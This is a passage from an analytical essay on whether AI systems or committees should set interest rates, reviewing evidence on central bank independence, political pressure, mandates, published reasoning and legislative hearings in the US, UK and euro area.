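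Other results are more favourable. In a 2021 study published through Germany's central bank, Natascha Hinterlang and Alina Tänzer found that learned rules beat both standard formulas and the Fed's actual decisions in simulations based on US data from 1987 to 2007. But they too assumed that the economy would keep responding as it had before, which Goodhart's law calls into question. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes only that elaborate learning methods don't dominate simple ones in small models of monetary policy. A more powerful AI might master these simulations without learning anything about how people would react to being governed by it.

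### Imitating the committee

Other researchers have used language models to imitate the committee's debates. In *FedSight AI*, Hou, Rao and colleagues (2025) had several AI agents play members of the FOMC. The agents read economic data and the Beige Book, the Fed's regular summary of business conditions around the country, then debated the options and voted. The best version predicted 93.75 percent of the decisions in 2023 and 2024, which corresponds to 15 of the 16 scheduled meetings. Guessing "no change" every time would have been correct for nine of them.

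This is less impressive than it sounds, because Fed officials usually signal their intentions and investors had also foreseen most of those decisions. A language model's training data may even have included the outcome.

A similar experiment over a longer period had much worse results. *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs for Monetary Policy Decision* (2025) covers 60 meetings between 2000 and 2025. Its agents had an F1 score of 0.48, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. They tended strongly to predict no change, but less so when they debated one another.

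Neither experiment tested whether the agents would make better decisions than the committee. An agent that imitated the FOMC perfectly would have kept rates near zero throughout 2021, as the committee did.

Central banks use AI mostly to prepare for decisions. In 2023, Michele Lenza and two colleagues at the ECB tested a machine-learning model for forecasting inflation and found that its central forecasts moved closely with the bank's official ones, which include experts' judgement. In 2025, Michele Bullock, the governor of Australia's central bank, said the bank was using AI to search and summarise information but not to set policy. People still cast every vote at the Fed, the ECB and the Bank of England. An AI forecast can influence those votes, but committee members have to defend the decision as their own.

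### A formula or a search

A computer could set interest rates by following the Taylor rule or by running a program that searches for the best rate, but a legislature would be agreeing to very different things. Before voting for the Taylor rule, a member of Congress can ask what the rate would be with inflation at 4 percent and output at potential, learn that it would be 7 percent, and object. With a search program, Congress would know the objective but not the decisions that would follow, as is the case when it gives a committee a mandate.

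Such a program therefore still exercises discretion, in the sense that matters to a legislature, even though it has replaced the people on the committee. Like the Bank of England, it has instrument independence. Friedman's complaint about price targets applies to it, because an objective leaves a lot of leeway, and so does Taylor's complaint about central banks that have only a goal.

Some systems fall between the two. Once training stops, the best program from Wang and colleagues is a table listing a preferred action for each of 1,512 situations. Congress could print it on about thirty pages and vote on it. Members could look up any response in advance, but the table wouldn't include the kind of reasoning Vanik wanted to argue with. A neural network that has stopped learning is harder to inspect. Officials can test it on as many cases as they like, but if it takes in thousands of statistics,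 they can't test every combination. If a system keeps learning after Congress approves it, nobody can inspect next year's policy in advance, because the system hasn't learned it yet.

A search program has one democratic advantage over a committee, because its designers have to write down how much each aim counts. Wang and colleagues gave a miss on unemployment half the weight of an equal miss on inflation, and they admit that such choices are somewhat arbitrary. Congress could debate and change that weight. The FOMC's twelve voters don't have to state a weight, and they may not agree on one. But a vote on the weights would still be a vote on aims, and it wouldn't determine which actions the program takes.

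The same distinction applies outside monetary policy. A law that raised unemployment benefits by $20 a week for each percentage-point rise in the unemployment rate would be a formula. Each change could take effect on the day the figures came out, and claimants could work out next month's payment. A wellbeing-optimising AI that reset benefits to whatever level it predicted would raise life satisfaction most would be exercising discretion, even if it published its objective in full. The formula would respond just as quickly, so a legislature would need a reason other than speed to choose the AI, such as evidence that it would set payments better.

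## Does independence produce better results?

If the commitment argument is right, independent central banks should deliver lower inflation without slower growth. The earliest evidence came from simple comparisons between countries. Later researchers studied what happened after politicians interfered with a central bank.

### Scoring the law

Researchers compare central bank independence across countries by scoring each country's laws. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti published the most widely copied index in 1992. They scored the laws of 72 countries from 0 to 1 on matters such as who sets policy, how freely the bank may lend to the government, and who can dismiss the governor. For the length of the governor's term, they gave 1 for more than eight years, 0.5 for five years, and 0 for less than four.

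In *Reforms in central bank design*, Davide Romelli built a longer index from 42 questions, including new ones on the bank's finances and disclosure requirements. He extended it to cover 155 countries from 1923 to 2023 in *New data and recent trends in central bank independence*. Any such index requires judgement about what to count and how much weight to give it. In *Central Bank Independence and Accountability*, Eijffinger and de Haan (2026) point out that most indices descend from Cukierman's, yet give some central banks strikingly different scores.

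The best-known result is from 1993, when Alberto Alesina and Larry Summers compared 16 rich countries. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, averaged about 3 percent inflation between 1955 and 1988. Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent, averaged about 8 percent. SUERF's *Central bank independence and inflation* (2023) describes the correlation as nearly perfect. Growth was no slower or more volatile in the countries with independent banks, so low inflation did not seem to have hurt their economies.

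Cukierman and his colleagues found a similar pattern in rich countries but none in poorer ones. They suspected that governments in poorer countries often ignored the law, so they also counted how often each country replaced its central bank governor. By that measure, the link between independence and low inflation reappeared. But high inflation can get a governor dismissed, so frequent replacements may be a result of inflation as well as a cause.

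Later studies reached conflicting results, so Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan combined 59 of them statistically in *Inflation and Central Bank Independence* (2010). They found clear publication bias, meaning that studies with striking results were more likely to be published, but a real link between independence and lower inflation remained after they allowed for this. Two versions of their abstract differ on how robust the link is. They attribute none of the disagreement between studies to the choice of index in the published version, but report in the other that results for rich countries were sensitive to both the index and the period.

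Samples that include more countries haven't settled the matter. In his speech *Central bank independence* (2026), Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, cites one study that found a significant link only in developing countries and another that found it only in advanced ones. A third, covering more than 100 countries, found a significant effect in only a minority of them. Nagel still concludes that independence lowers inflation. An ECB blog post on 155 central banks over 50 years reaches the same conclusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026). Both Nagel and the ECB have an interest in that conclusion, but many academic economists also accept it.

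### Why the correlation may mislead

Germany's low inflation may have had more to do with its voters than with its central bank law. After the hyperinflation of 1923, many Germans were determined to avoid another, and such a public tends to both demand stable prices and support a law protecting the central bank. The economist Adam Posen made a related argument in the 1990s about banks and investors, who generally oppose inflation and lobby for independence where they are strong. In either case, the same law might achieve little in a country with different attitudes.

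Good government in general is another possible explanation. EconoFact notes that countries with more effective governments tend to have lower inflation. A government that can collect taxes reliably has less need to pay its bills with new money, regardless of its central bank law.

Economists would normally deal with such problems by following each country over time, since its history and habits stay much the same when its law changes. But central bank laws seldom change, and Romelli (2022) found that reforms tend to follow high inflation. If a country passes a reform when inflation is at 40 percent, inflation will probably fall over the next few years even if the reform does nothing. Comparing countries in a single year can instead understate the effect of independence, because countries that have just had high inflation may also have new independence laws.

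Nagel cites several studies that tried to correct for these problems. Most still found that independence lowers inflation, but often by less than the simple comparisons suggested.

### When governments replace the governor

Changes of governor are much more frequent than changes in the law, and some happen because politicians want a different policy. *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, covers 132 changes of governor between 2000 and 2024 in 11 advanced and 17 emerging economies, counting the euro area as one economy.

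They first set aside changes that followed the normal rules without any reported quarrel or favouritism. All three then separately read the news coverage of the rest and excluded changes caused by personal scandals. They classified 50 of the 132 changes, or 38 percent, as politically motivated. These were concentrated in a few countries and were more common in emerging economies (45 of 93 changes) than in advanced ones (5 of 39).

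They also classified the incoming governors as orthodox or unorthodox. An orthodox governor relies on conventional tools such as the short-term interest rate and keeps monetary policy separate from the government's budget. An unorthodox one is more willing to experiment, or to help the government finance itself. Of the 50 political changes, 32 brought in an orthodox governor and 18 an unorthodox one.

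The table shows how professional forecasters reacted under each type of governor. The first two columns show how much expected inflation rose after inflation came in one point higher than forecast. The last column shows how much forecasters expected the interest rate to rise for each extra point of expected inflation.

| How the governor took office | Inflation expected one year ahead | Inflation expected three years ahead | Expected interest rate |
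|---|---|---|---|
| Without political motives | +0.36 points | +0.06 points | +0.73 points |
| Politically, orthodox | +0.45 points | +0.03 points | +0.59 points |
| Politically, unorthodox | +0.94 points | +0.20 points | +0.49 points |

When people trust a central bank, a bad month of inflation barely changes their forecast of inflation three years ahead. Economists call such expectations anchored. Expectations were as well anchored under orthodox political appointees as under governors appointed in the ordinary way, although forecasters expected the political appointees to be somewhat softer on inflation. Under unorthodox appointees, three-year expectations moved more than three times as much as under ordinary governors.

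Countries that make political appointments could still differ from others in ways that affect these figures. Bolhuis and colleagues therefore followed each economy for two years after a new governor was announced and compared it with economies that kept the same governor over that period. They controlled for recent inflation, growth, exchange rates and interest rates.

After political changes, short-term interest rates fell, both before and after adjusting for inflation. Inflation and economic growth rose. Forecasts of government budgets hardly moved, so a burst of public spending probably doesn't explain the growth. After routine changes, interest rates did not shift notably. The margins of error are wide, so the size of each effect is very uncertain.

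The rise in inflation came mostly from unorthodox appointees and tended to begin about nine months after the announcement. Under orthodox appointees, the effect on inflation was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the rise in growth was slightly more reliable.

Bolhuis and colleagues used a different method for long-run expectations because forecasters report them less often. They compared each country that changed governor with a weighted mix of countries whose inflation had been moving similarly. Over the two years after an unorthodox political appointment, expected inflation five years ahead rose by about 1 percentage point relative to that mix. It hardly moved after orthodox political appointments or routine ones. Expectations of long-run growth did not improve in any group, so forecasters did not think easier money would make these countries permanently richer.

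Long-run inflation expectations exceeded the official target by about 1 percentage point in countries where most changes of central bank governor were political, and by more than 2 points where nearly all were. Romelli's scores for legal independence showed no such relationship with expectations. Several countries had laws that appeared to protect the central bank strongly, but their governments replaced governors when it suited them.

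This is better evidence than the early correlations, but the study has two weaknesses. Governments choose when to replace a governor, and they may do so because of plans that don't appear in the data. The labels also depend partly on hindsight, because Bolhuis and colleagues used a language model to collect news articles from each governor's whole term before deciding who was unorthodox. A governor who cut rates while prices soared would probably be labeled unorthodox, so it is less surprising that inflation rose under unorthodox governors.

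"Politically motivated" also covers very different events. In 2015 Argentina's incoming president, Mauricio Macri, called the central bank's governor unqualified and replaced him with Federico Sturzenegger, an academic economist who later introduced an inflation target. The study counts this change as politically motivated, just as it would count a president's appointment of a loyal friend to print money.

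The results therefore only partly support insulation. Politicians who got their own governor also got faster growth, at least for a while, and expectations suffered lasting harm only when that governor rejected conventional policy. One could conclude that a country should restrict whom politicians may appoint and worry less about their motives. But the results also fit McCallum's argument for insulation, in which the benefits of easy money arrive before the inflation, so two years may be too short to see all of the harm.

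### Turkey

Turkey shows how large that harm can become. Between July 2019 and March 2021, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who believed that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed three central bank governors. From September to December 2021, the bank cut its policy rate from 19 to 14 percent, although inflation was already close to 20 percent. In October 2022, official inflation reached 85.5 percent, and the bank cut the rate to 10.5 percent that month. Anyone lending at that rate was losing much of their money's value each year.

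After winning re-election in May 2023, Erdoğan appointed new officials, who raised the rate to 50 percent by March 2024. Inflation fell to about 31 percent by the end of 2025. Energy prices account for some of the surge, but inflation peaked at around 10 percent in most rich countries hit by the same shock. Turkey is an extreme case, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if a finance minister in a stable democracy merely had a say over interest rates.

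### Pressure without a dismissal

Politicians can also influence a governor they leave in office. In *Political Pressure on the Fed*, Thomas Drechsel (2026) went through the daily schedules of US presidents from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials. Nixon had 160 and Clinton had six.

Many of these contacts were innocent, since a president may want advice during a recession. Drechsel therefore built his analysis around Nixon's pressure on Arthur Burns before the 1972 election. In late 1971 the two men were in contact 17 times in each of two successive quarters. In his private diary, Burns describes the pressure but never admits to giving in. The committee's votes are better evidence of whether he did. From Burns's arrival until the election, its members cast 22 dissenting votes, 20 of them for tighter policy than Burns obtained. Between the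 election and Nixon's resignation, 12 of the 17 dissents were for easier policy.

Drechsel then used a statistical model of the whole period to separate political pressure from other reasons for contact. The model assumes that pressure increases contacts, lowers interest rates and raises prices, and that it explains most of the contacts in late 1971. The rise in prices over the first six months is therefore an assumption, but the data determined how much prices rose after that and for how long.

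Ten extra contacts in a quarter were associated with interest rates about 1 percentage point lower and, after several years, prices about 4 percent higher. Six months of pressure at half Nixon's level would amount to 17 contacts, so the effect on prices would be 1.7 times as large, or about 7 percent, which is roughly 0.7 points of extra inflation a year over ten years. Total output did not clearly increase.

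These estimates are imprecise, and they depend heavily on one president, Nixon, and his friend Burns, the Fed chair. Nixon also ended the dollar's link to gold in August 1971, which could have raised prices by itself. Drechsel tested this by looking for a general inflationary shock in 1971 without using the contacts, and found only a brief rise in prices. His estimates were similar when he added President Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s. In the economist Robert Hetzel's account, Burns believed that inflation came from causes such as union power rather than from monetary policy, so he might have kept money easy even without pressure from Nixon.

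Drechsel's finding on output seems to conflict with the faster growth that Bolhuis and colleagues found, but the margins of error are wide enough for both to be right. Drechsel also suggests why pressure might raise output less than an ordinary rate cut does. Newspapers report the pressure, so people expect more inflation, and in the commitment model only surprise inflation raises output.

Investors do seem to think political pressure can influence the Fed. In *Threats to Central Bank Independence*, Bianchi, Kind and Kung (2019) measured how the prices of federal funds futures changed within minutes of tweets in which Donald Trump, during his first term, demanded looser policy. These contracts pay out according to the federal funds rate in a later month, so their prices reflect the rate investors expect. The tweets changed those expectations, which should not have happened if investors had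 thought the Fed immune to pressure.

The average tweet lowered the expected rate by only 0.0026 percentage points, equivalent to raising the chance of a quarter-point cut by about 1 percentage point. Together, the tweets lowered expected rates by 0.10 points over short horizons and 0.27 over long ones. Measured over a full day instead of minutes, the totals were 0.64 and 1.15 points, though a day also leaves time for other news to affect prices.

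Bianchi and colleagues also found signs that the Fed's actual policy became easier after the tweets. The Fed cut rates three times in 2019, but inflation was below its target, so it also had ordinary reasons to cut. Two economists at Germany's central bank found that investors again expected lower rates when Trump renewed his pressure on the Fed in 2025. According to Nagel, share prices and the dollar also fell, but expected inflation did not rise. He thinks investors were worried about American institutions more broadly.

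For *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (2021), the economist Carola Binder used regular country reports to track political pressure on 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018. In an average year, about 10 percent of the banks reportedly faced pressure, nearly always for looser policy. Countries with more pressure had higher inflation that took longer to fade. In an earlier summary, Binder wrote that pressure was unrelated to legal independence overall, though in lower-income countries, banks with more legal independence faced slightly less pressure.

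Binder's method misses pressure that stays private, and analysts may write more about political quarrels when inflation is already high. But her results and those of Bolhuis and colleagues, based on different data, both suggest that legal independence alone offers limited protection. Governments have meanwhile kept strengthening it. IMFS (2026), a research institute in Frankfurt, cites Romelli's count of 35 reforms after 2016 that increased it and only seven that reduced it.

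Nagel cites a study by Vasso Ioannidou and co-authors that may help explain the gap. It found that appointments have become more political as the laws have grown stronger. A government that can no longer give orders to its central bank has more reason to choose a governor who already favors the policies it wants.

### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

The recent surge in prices is the most obvious evidence against independent central banks. Annual inflation peaked at 9.1 percent in the United States in June 2022, and at 10.6 percent in the euro area and 11.1 percent in Britain that October. All three central banks aimed for 2 percent and could raise rates whenever they chose. The Fed began raising them in March 2022 and the ECB only in July.

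Defenders of the central banks reply that much of the inflation came from events no central bank controls. The pandemic closed factories and delayed shipping, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 drove up energy and food prices. Because rate rises work slowly, the banks would have had to act in 2020 or early 2021, when unemployment was high, to do much about prices in 2022.

Brazil's experience supports this reply. Its central bank gained legal independence in February 2021 and began raising rates the next month, taking its policy rate from 2 percent to 13.75 percent in about 17 months. Inflation still reached 12.1 percent in April 2022, though it might have gone higher if the bank had not acted early.

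Supply problems are a weaker excuse for the Fed, because American demand was also strong after the government's large relief payments, and the Taylor rule implied higher rates by mid-2021. No president had told the Fed to wait. Its policymakers misjudged the inflation, as did many outside economists. Independence guards against political temptation, so it could not have prevented that mistake.

The subsequent fall in inflation is more favourable to independence. US inflation fell to 3 percent by June 2023 with unemployment at only 3.6 percent, whereas unemployment had passed 10 percent when Paul Volcker brought inflation down in the early 1980s. Euro area inflation was back at 2 percent by June 2025. If people had stopped believing in the inflation targets, they would have demanded bigger pay rises, and the central banks would probably have needed a deeper slowdown to bring inflation down.

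But defenders of independence cannot credit it with all of the fall in inflation. Shipping recovered and energy prices fell, which would have lowered inflation whoever set interest rates. Anyone who blames supply problems for much of the rise must also accept that the end of those problems explains much of the fall. The recovery is also incomplete in some countries. Inflation in Britain touched 2 percent in May 2024 but was back at 3.8 percent in the summer of 2025, and US inflation was still above target in October 2026.

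Together, the studies provide reasonable evidence that keeping politicians from pushing for easy money lowers inflation, especially where they would otherwise install someone who rejects conventional policy. The evidence that a country can get this result by passing a law is much weaker. The studies also provide little evidence about how a moderate government would do if it controlled interest rates openly and answered to voters for the results, because most of the cases involve a government interfering with a bank that was supposed to be independent.

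### Did speed matter?

None of these studies tests whether changing policy often helps. They compare central banks by their laws, by how governors took office, or by how much pressure politicians applied. If an independent committee and one under a minister's control meet on the same dates, a difference in their results cannot be due to how often they meet.

Meeting more often doesn't by itself keep inflation low. Turkey's monetary policy committee met every month in late 2021, which let it cut rates four times in a row while inflation was rising. Swiss inflation peaked at only 3.5 percent in 2022, even though the Swiss central bank normally decides quarterly. The Swiss case shows that a country can keep inflation fairly low with four scheduled decisions a year, but not that slower is better, because a strong currency and cheaper energy also helped.

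A real test would compare similar central banks that meet at different intervals, or the same bank before and after a change of schedule. The Fed's plan to set rates at fewer meetings may eventually provide one, though the change is probably too small to have a measurable effect. Nobody has changed interest rates daily in a real economy for long enough to judge the results. Supporters of an AI system that adjusted benefits or taxes every day would therefore need separate evidence that the extra adjustments help.

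## Do mandates, published reasons and hearings hold a committee to account?

The Federal Reserve misjudged inflation in 2021 despite its independence. Accountability, the duty to disclose and justify decisions to a body that can impose consequences, is meant to help with such mistakes. Short of dismissing officials or overriding them, legislatures rely on the mandate, published reasons and hearings. Downey thinks these would not be enough even if they worked perfectly.

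### What the mandates leave open

The three central banks have quite different mandates.

| | Bank of England | Federal Reserve | ECB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims in law | Price stability and, subject to that, the government's economic policy | Maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates | Price stability and, subject to that, the EU's general economic policies |
| Does the law rank them? | Yes | No | Yes |
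| Who chose 2 percent? | The government | The Federal Reserve | The ECB |
| When do elected officials restate the aims? | At least once a year | No set date | No set date |

Britain's mandate is the most specific. Each year the Chancellor sends the governor a letter, called the remit, that defines price stability and describes the government's economic policy. In *Remit for the Monetary Policy Committee*, Chancellor Reeves (2024) set a target of 2 percent inflation that "applies at all times". She let the committee miss it temporarily after a shock if hitting it would make output too volatile. The remit doesn't define "temporarily", but the committee must publish how long it intends to take to return inflation to the target and what trade-off it has made between inflation and output.

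The Federal Reserve's mandate gives no guidance on what to do when its aims conflict. The ECB's mandate puts price stability first, but its second aim is to support the EU's objectives, which, as van 't Klooster points out, include peace, linguistic diversity and the sustainable development of the Earth. The treaties don't rank these objectives, so the ECB can decide which of them deserve attention.

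Even a clear priority for stable prices leaves a central bank with a lot of freedom. Van 't Klooster contrasts the Bank of England, which tolerated higher inflation after the Brexit vote, with the German central bank, which refused to let inflation rise after reunification in 1990. A deep recession followed in Germany.

Setting the inflation target every year, as Britain does, is unusual. The Bank of England told members of Parliament that many other central banks set their own target or agree one with the government, with a review perhaps every five years (Financial News, *Bank of England tells MPs annual remit setting is atypical*, 2026). In practice, the British target hardly ever changes. Jeremy Hunt kept it in November 2023, after inflation had exceeded it for more than two years (Gulliver-Needham, *Chancellor Hunt reaffirms commitment to BoE's 2% inflation target*). John Healey kept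 it again in October 2026, when the latest inflation figure he cited was 3.1 percent (Financial News, *Healey confirms 2% inflation target for MPC with CPI at 3.1%*, 2026).

The yearly letter limits the committee. After missing 2 percent for two years, the committee can't announce that 3 percent is good enough. The Federal Reserve and the ECB could, in principle, change their own targets.

A mandate can also weaken as politicians add to it. A House of Lords committee counted 31 matters that the Bank of England must consider or "have regard to" across all its work, including climate change and international competitiveness. With so many, officials can find one to support almost anything they want to do. According to City AM's *Bank of England needs ‘pruning’ to deliver*, the committee advised the Treasury to shorten the list. Lord Bridges, speaking for the committee in Parallel Parliament's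 *Bank of England (Economic Affairs Committee Report) Debate* (2024), warned of a "democratic deficit" and proposed that Parliament review the Bank's remit and operations every five years. In the written answer *Bank of England*, Treasury minister Livermore (2026) ruled out any plans to change the monetary policy remit.

### The Brexit decision

The Bank of England's decision of August 2016 shows how much discretion a committee can have even when its target is precise. The pound had fallen by 9 percent after the vote to leave the European Union, which made imports more expensive. The committee also expected firms to invest less and households to spend less. Higher interest rates would have held down inflation but deepened the slowdown.

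The committee chose to support the economy. It cut Bank Rate from 0.5 to 0.25 percent, offered banks cheap funding, and agreed to buy another £60 billion of government bonds and up to £10 billion of company bonds. In the Bank of England's *Inflation Report Press Conference* (2016), Mark Carney, then the governor, said that inflation would probably be 2.4 percent both two and three years later. The committee would take longer than its usual 18 to 24 months to return inflation to the target.

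In a January 2017 speech, Carney said that without the stimulus, output would have fallen 1.5 percent below the economy's capacity and about 250,000 jobs would have been lost, according to The Independent's *Brexit latest*. He was comparing the stimulus with doing nothing, although Van 't Klooster presents the figure as the result of raising rates. City AM's *Bank of England governor Mark Carney claims stimulus package in August saved* quotes Carney as saying that, without it, inflation would probably have been around the target.

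In the same speech, Carney (2017), in *Lambda*, described the committee's problem with a version of the cost function that economists use to explain inflation bias:

(inflation − target)² + λ(output gap)²

λ is again the weight on output, but here the committee aims for normal output rather than something higher. Carney's figures allow a rough calculation. With no stimulus, inflation is on target and the output gap is 1.5 percent, so the cost is 2.25λ. With the stimulus, inflation is 0.4 points too high, which costs 0.16. Suppose the stimulus closed half the output gap. The remaining gap of 0.75 percent costs another 0.56λ. The stimulus is then the better choice for anyone whose λ is above about 0.1, meaning anyone who gives output at least a tenth of the weight that inflation gets.

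Few people would put so little weight on jobs, so the decision to provide some stimulus was easy to defend. The size of the stimulus is harder to justify from the remit, which gives no value for λ. A committee with a higher λ might have cut further and accepted 2.8 percent inflation, and one with a lower λ might have stopped at 2.2 percent. Carney argued that society chooses the ends while the committee chooses the means "within pre-set boundaries", but he conceded that nobody can write down every short-run trade-off in advance.

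Later events weakened his case. Unemployment was 4.9 percent in August 2016, and the committee expected it to reach about 5.5 percent within two years even with the stimulus. Unemployment instead fell to about 4.3 percent by the end of 2017, when inflation reached 3.1 percent. The stimulus can't explain the error in the unemployment forecast, because the forecast already allowed for its effects. Anyone can make this comparison because the committee published its forecast along with its decision.

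### Did the Federal Reserve leave its mandate behind?

The year before he became chair of the Federal Reserve, Kevin Warsh made the more serious charge that it was behaving like a general-purpose government agency (Warsh 2025, *Commanding Heights*). He objected that it had joined the central banks' climate network, encouraged government spending during the pandemic, and kept buying government bonds long after the emergency of 2008. The bond purchases made borrowing cheaper for the government, which in his view made it easier for Congress to spend. Warsh had supported the first round of purchases as a Fed governor, but he disagreed with the second and resigned soon after it.

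Warsh's best example concerns the wording of the mandate. In August 2020 the Federal Reserve described maximum employment as a "broad-based and inclusive goal". Many people took this to mean the Fed would accept somewhat higher inflation to help groups with high unemployment. Warsh argued that the new definition was a political gesture unless it changed policy, in which case Congress should have had a say.

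It is hard to say whether mandates, published reasons and hearings hold a committee to account. The Federal Reserve published its new strategy, its chair testified about it, and Congress left the law as it was. The Fed's mandate does not rank its goals, so legislators had no clear breach to accuse it of. If the Bank of England had redefined price stability, the Chancellor would have found it easier to object, because the government sets that definition.

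Warsh is less convincing when he links the drift to the inflation that followed. The Bank of England and the ECB had no such employment goal, and inflation in Britain and the euro area peaked higher than in the United States. He also blames poor models and heavy government spending, which seem more likely causes than membership of a climate network. The Federal Reserve left that network in January 2025, just before Donald Trump returned to office. Warsh remarks on the different political environment, and the election does seem to have prompted the Fed to leave after years of hearings had not.

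### What committees disclose

In November 2026 Britain's committee voted 8–1 to raise Bank Rate to 4 percent, with the dissenter preferring 4.25. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) explains what had changed. In July the committee had expected a weak economy to stop firms and workers from passing on higher energy costs. Energy prices then rose further and the economy proved stronger than expected, so the committee raised rates although it still saw little sign of those costs being passed on. It expected inflation of around 5 percent by mid-2027.

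Outsiders can test this reasoning later. If wages don't accelerate, critics can say that the committee acted too soon and identify the mistaken judgement.

In Britain, if inflation is more than 1 percentage point above or below the target, the governor must also write an open letter to the Chancellor explaining why and what the committee will do about it. The governor must write again if inflation is still outside that range three months later. In 1998 the economist Charlie Bean estimated that inflation would be that far from target 40 to 60 percent of the time. But the governor wrote no letters in the first ten years, and inflation stayed within a point of the target for 87 percent of the period from 1997 to 2021.

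Since then the letters have become routine. In one, the current governor, Andrew Bailey (2026), explained why inflation was 3.3 percent in March 2026. He attributed most of the surprise since February to motor fuel, which the conflict in the Middle East had made more expensive. But his figures show that energy directly contributed only 0.3 points to inflation, which was 1.3 points above target. Services prices were rising by 4.5 percent a year. The Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, therefore had grounds to ask why domestic inflation was still so high. She replied the same day in HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2026), thanking Bailey and acknowledging the forecast.

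Under the remit, the Chancellor's reply should confirm whether the committee has struck an appropriate balance. A Chancellor who thought it was moving too slowly could say so in public without giving an order. But a public disagreement might unsettle investors, and calling for faster action would mean calling for higher mortgage payments. The governor's letter also arrives too late to affect the decisions it explains. Because rate changes take up to two years to work, a governor may have to answer for votes cast long before the latest figures. In August 2016, Carney (2016) had to explain why inflation was only 0.5 percent on the same day he announced that inflation would overshoot the target.

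### Does publicity improve the debate?

Committee members may prepare better, but may also avoid risky arguments, if they know that outsiders will read what they say. An accident at the Federal Reserve let researchers test both possibilities.

Staff had taped FOMC meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, but most members believed that nobody kept a full record. In 1993, under pressure from Congress, Alan Greenspan disclosed that transcripts of the tapes existed. The Fed agreed to publish them after five years, so members now knew that the public would eventually be able to read what they had said.

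Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, compared how members spoke before and after the change, using a program that groups words into topics when they tend to occur together. Something else could have changed the committee's conversation at about the same time, so they also compared new members with experienced ones. New members still have reputations to make, so they should respond more strongly to an audience.

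They found both effects. When the committee discussed the state of the economy, new members covered more topics and cited more figures, which suggests better preparation. When it discussed the interest rate, they took less part in the back-and-forth and kept closer to the subjects Greenspan had raised.

To weigh the gain from preparation against the loss from conformity, Hansen and colleagues measured a member's influence by whether others later took up topics that member had introduced. New members became more influential after 1993, so the gain seems to have outweighed the loss. This is good evidence that publicity changed the debate, but it doesn't establish that the committee set better interest rates, since influential members can be wrong.

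The voting record is less encouraging. Calomiris (2020), writing in the Cato Journal, argues that members now settle embarrassing disagreements before the meeting. From 1957 to 2013, regional bank presidents dissented 241 times and governors 208 times, but only four of the governors' dissents came after 1993. The governors' average fell from more than five a year to one every five years, while the presidents' average fell only from about 4.6 to 3.6 a year.

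The new policy on transcripts applied to both governors and presidents, so it can't fully explain the governors' silence. Governors also work in the same building as the chair, which makes private bargaining easier. Seventy-eight percent of the presidents' dissents were for tighter policy, compared with 28 percent of the governors'. With the governors silent, the votes after 1993 showed little of the case for lower rates. In September 2024 Michelle Bowman became the first governor to dissent since 2005, and others followed in 2025.

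Warsh had faced the same trade-off in 2014, when he reviewed the Bank of England's transparency. He advised it to publish transcripts of the meetings at which members state their positions, but only after eight years, and to leave their earlier discussion unrecorded. The Bank accepted his advice. This lets members be wrong in private, but it also means that no one can later examine the part of the debate most likely to change minds.

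### When the forecasts fail

Publishing a forecast helps hold a committee to account only if someone examines the errors. After the Bank of England badly underestimated the inflation of 2021 and 2022, its board asked Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, to review its forecasting. In April 2024 he reported that the Bank's forecasts had been about as accurate as those of other central banks and British private forecasters. This is a partial defence of the Bank, since nearly everyone had missed the surge.

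Bernanke criticised the Bank's methods more strongly. Staff worked with outdated software, and their main economic model had serious shortcomings. He also thought the committee relied too heavily on a single central forecast when it explained its decisions. He wanted it to publish scenarios showing what it would do if events turned out differently, and to drop its fan charts, which show a range of possible outcomes as bands of colour.

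The Bank committed to all 12 of his recommendations. In January 2026 it published its first report evaluating its own forecasts, and in April the committee used three scenarios for energy prices and their effects on wages and other prices. Since November 2025 the minutes have included a short statement from each member.

Scenarios convey uncertainty more honestly, but they make it harder to show that the committee was wrong, because one of three published inflation paths is likely to end up fairly close to the truth. This makes the yearly evaluation more important. Warsh would publish less. In his 2025 lecture he argued that policymakers who reveal a forecast can become "prisoners of their own words", defending it after the facts have changed. This may well happen, but if a committee publishes no forecast, legislators can judge it only by outcomes, which depend heavily on luck.

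### What legislators ask

The chair of the Federal Reserve testifies to committees of both houses of Congress twice a year, and the ECB's president appears before the European Parliament every quarter. Members of Britain's interest-rate committee regularly answer questions from the House of Commons Treasury Committee. Researchers have used transcripts of these hearings to measure what legislators talk about.

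In *Deliberating American Monetary Policy* (2013), the political scientist Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey used software to identify the characteristic words and arguments in FOMC meetings and congressional hearings from 1976 to 2008, then interviewed people who had taken part. She found that FOMC members tried to persuade one another about policy, while members of Congress were relatively passive on its details. Members of Congress have good reasons to use their few minutes of questioning on other topics, since a question about a closed factory will interest their voters more than one about the output gap.

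Fraccaroli, Giovannini and Jamet (2020) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Central Banks in Parliaments*, which analysed the topics and tone of hearings with the Bank of England, the ECB and the Federal Reserve from 1999 to 2019. The central bank's legal objectives most influenced what legislators discussed. Hearings focused less on price stability when unemployment was high, and their tone became more negative when inflation was further from its target. Legislators therefore asked about roughly the right things and noticed when results were poor.

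These findings are compatible because a legislator can complain about inflation, which counts as a relevant topic, without asking why the committee rejected a larger rate rise. Counting words can't distinguish a probing question from a speech that mentions prices.

Some members of the European Parliament evidently use its hearings with the ECB, known as the Monetary Dialogue, to judge the euro itself, and much of the criticism there may have little to do with interest rates. Fraccaroli, Giovannini and Jamet, with Eric Persson, studied the tone of some 1,900 speeches by members over the same two decades. A member's tone towards the ECB depended more on whether the member's party favoured European integration than on whether it was left or right.

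Hearings also take place after the vote, and the committee does not have to change course in response to questions. Hearings may still affect decisions in advance. In 1996 Greenspan warned that Congress would object to an inflation target, which helped delay one for years. But the prospect of an objection mattered because Congress could change the law, and he would have had less reason to worry about a body that could only ask questions.

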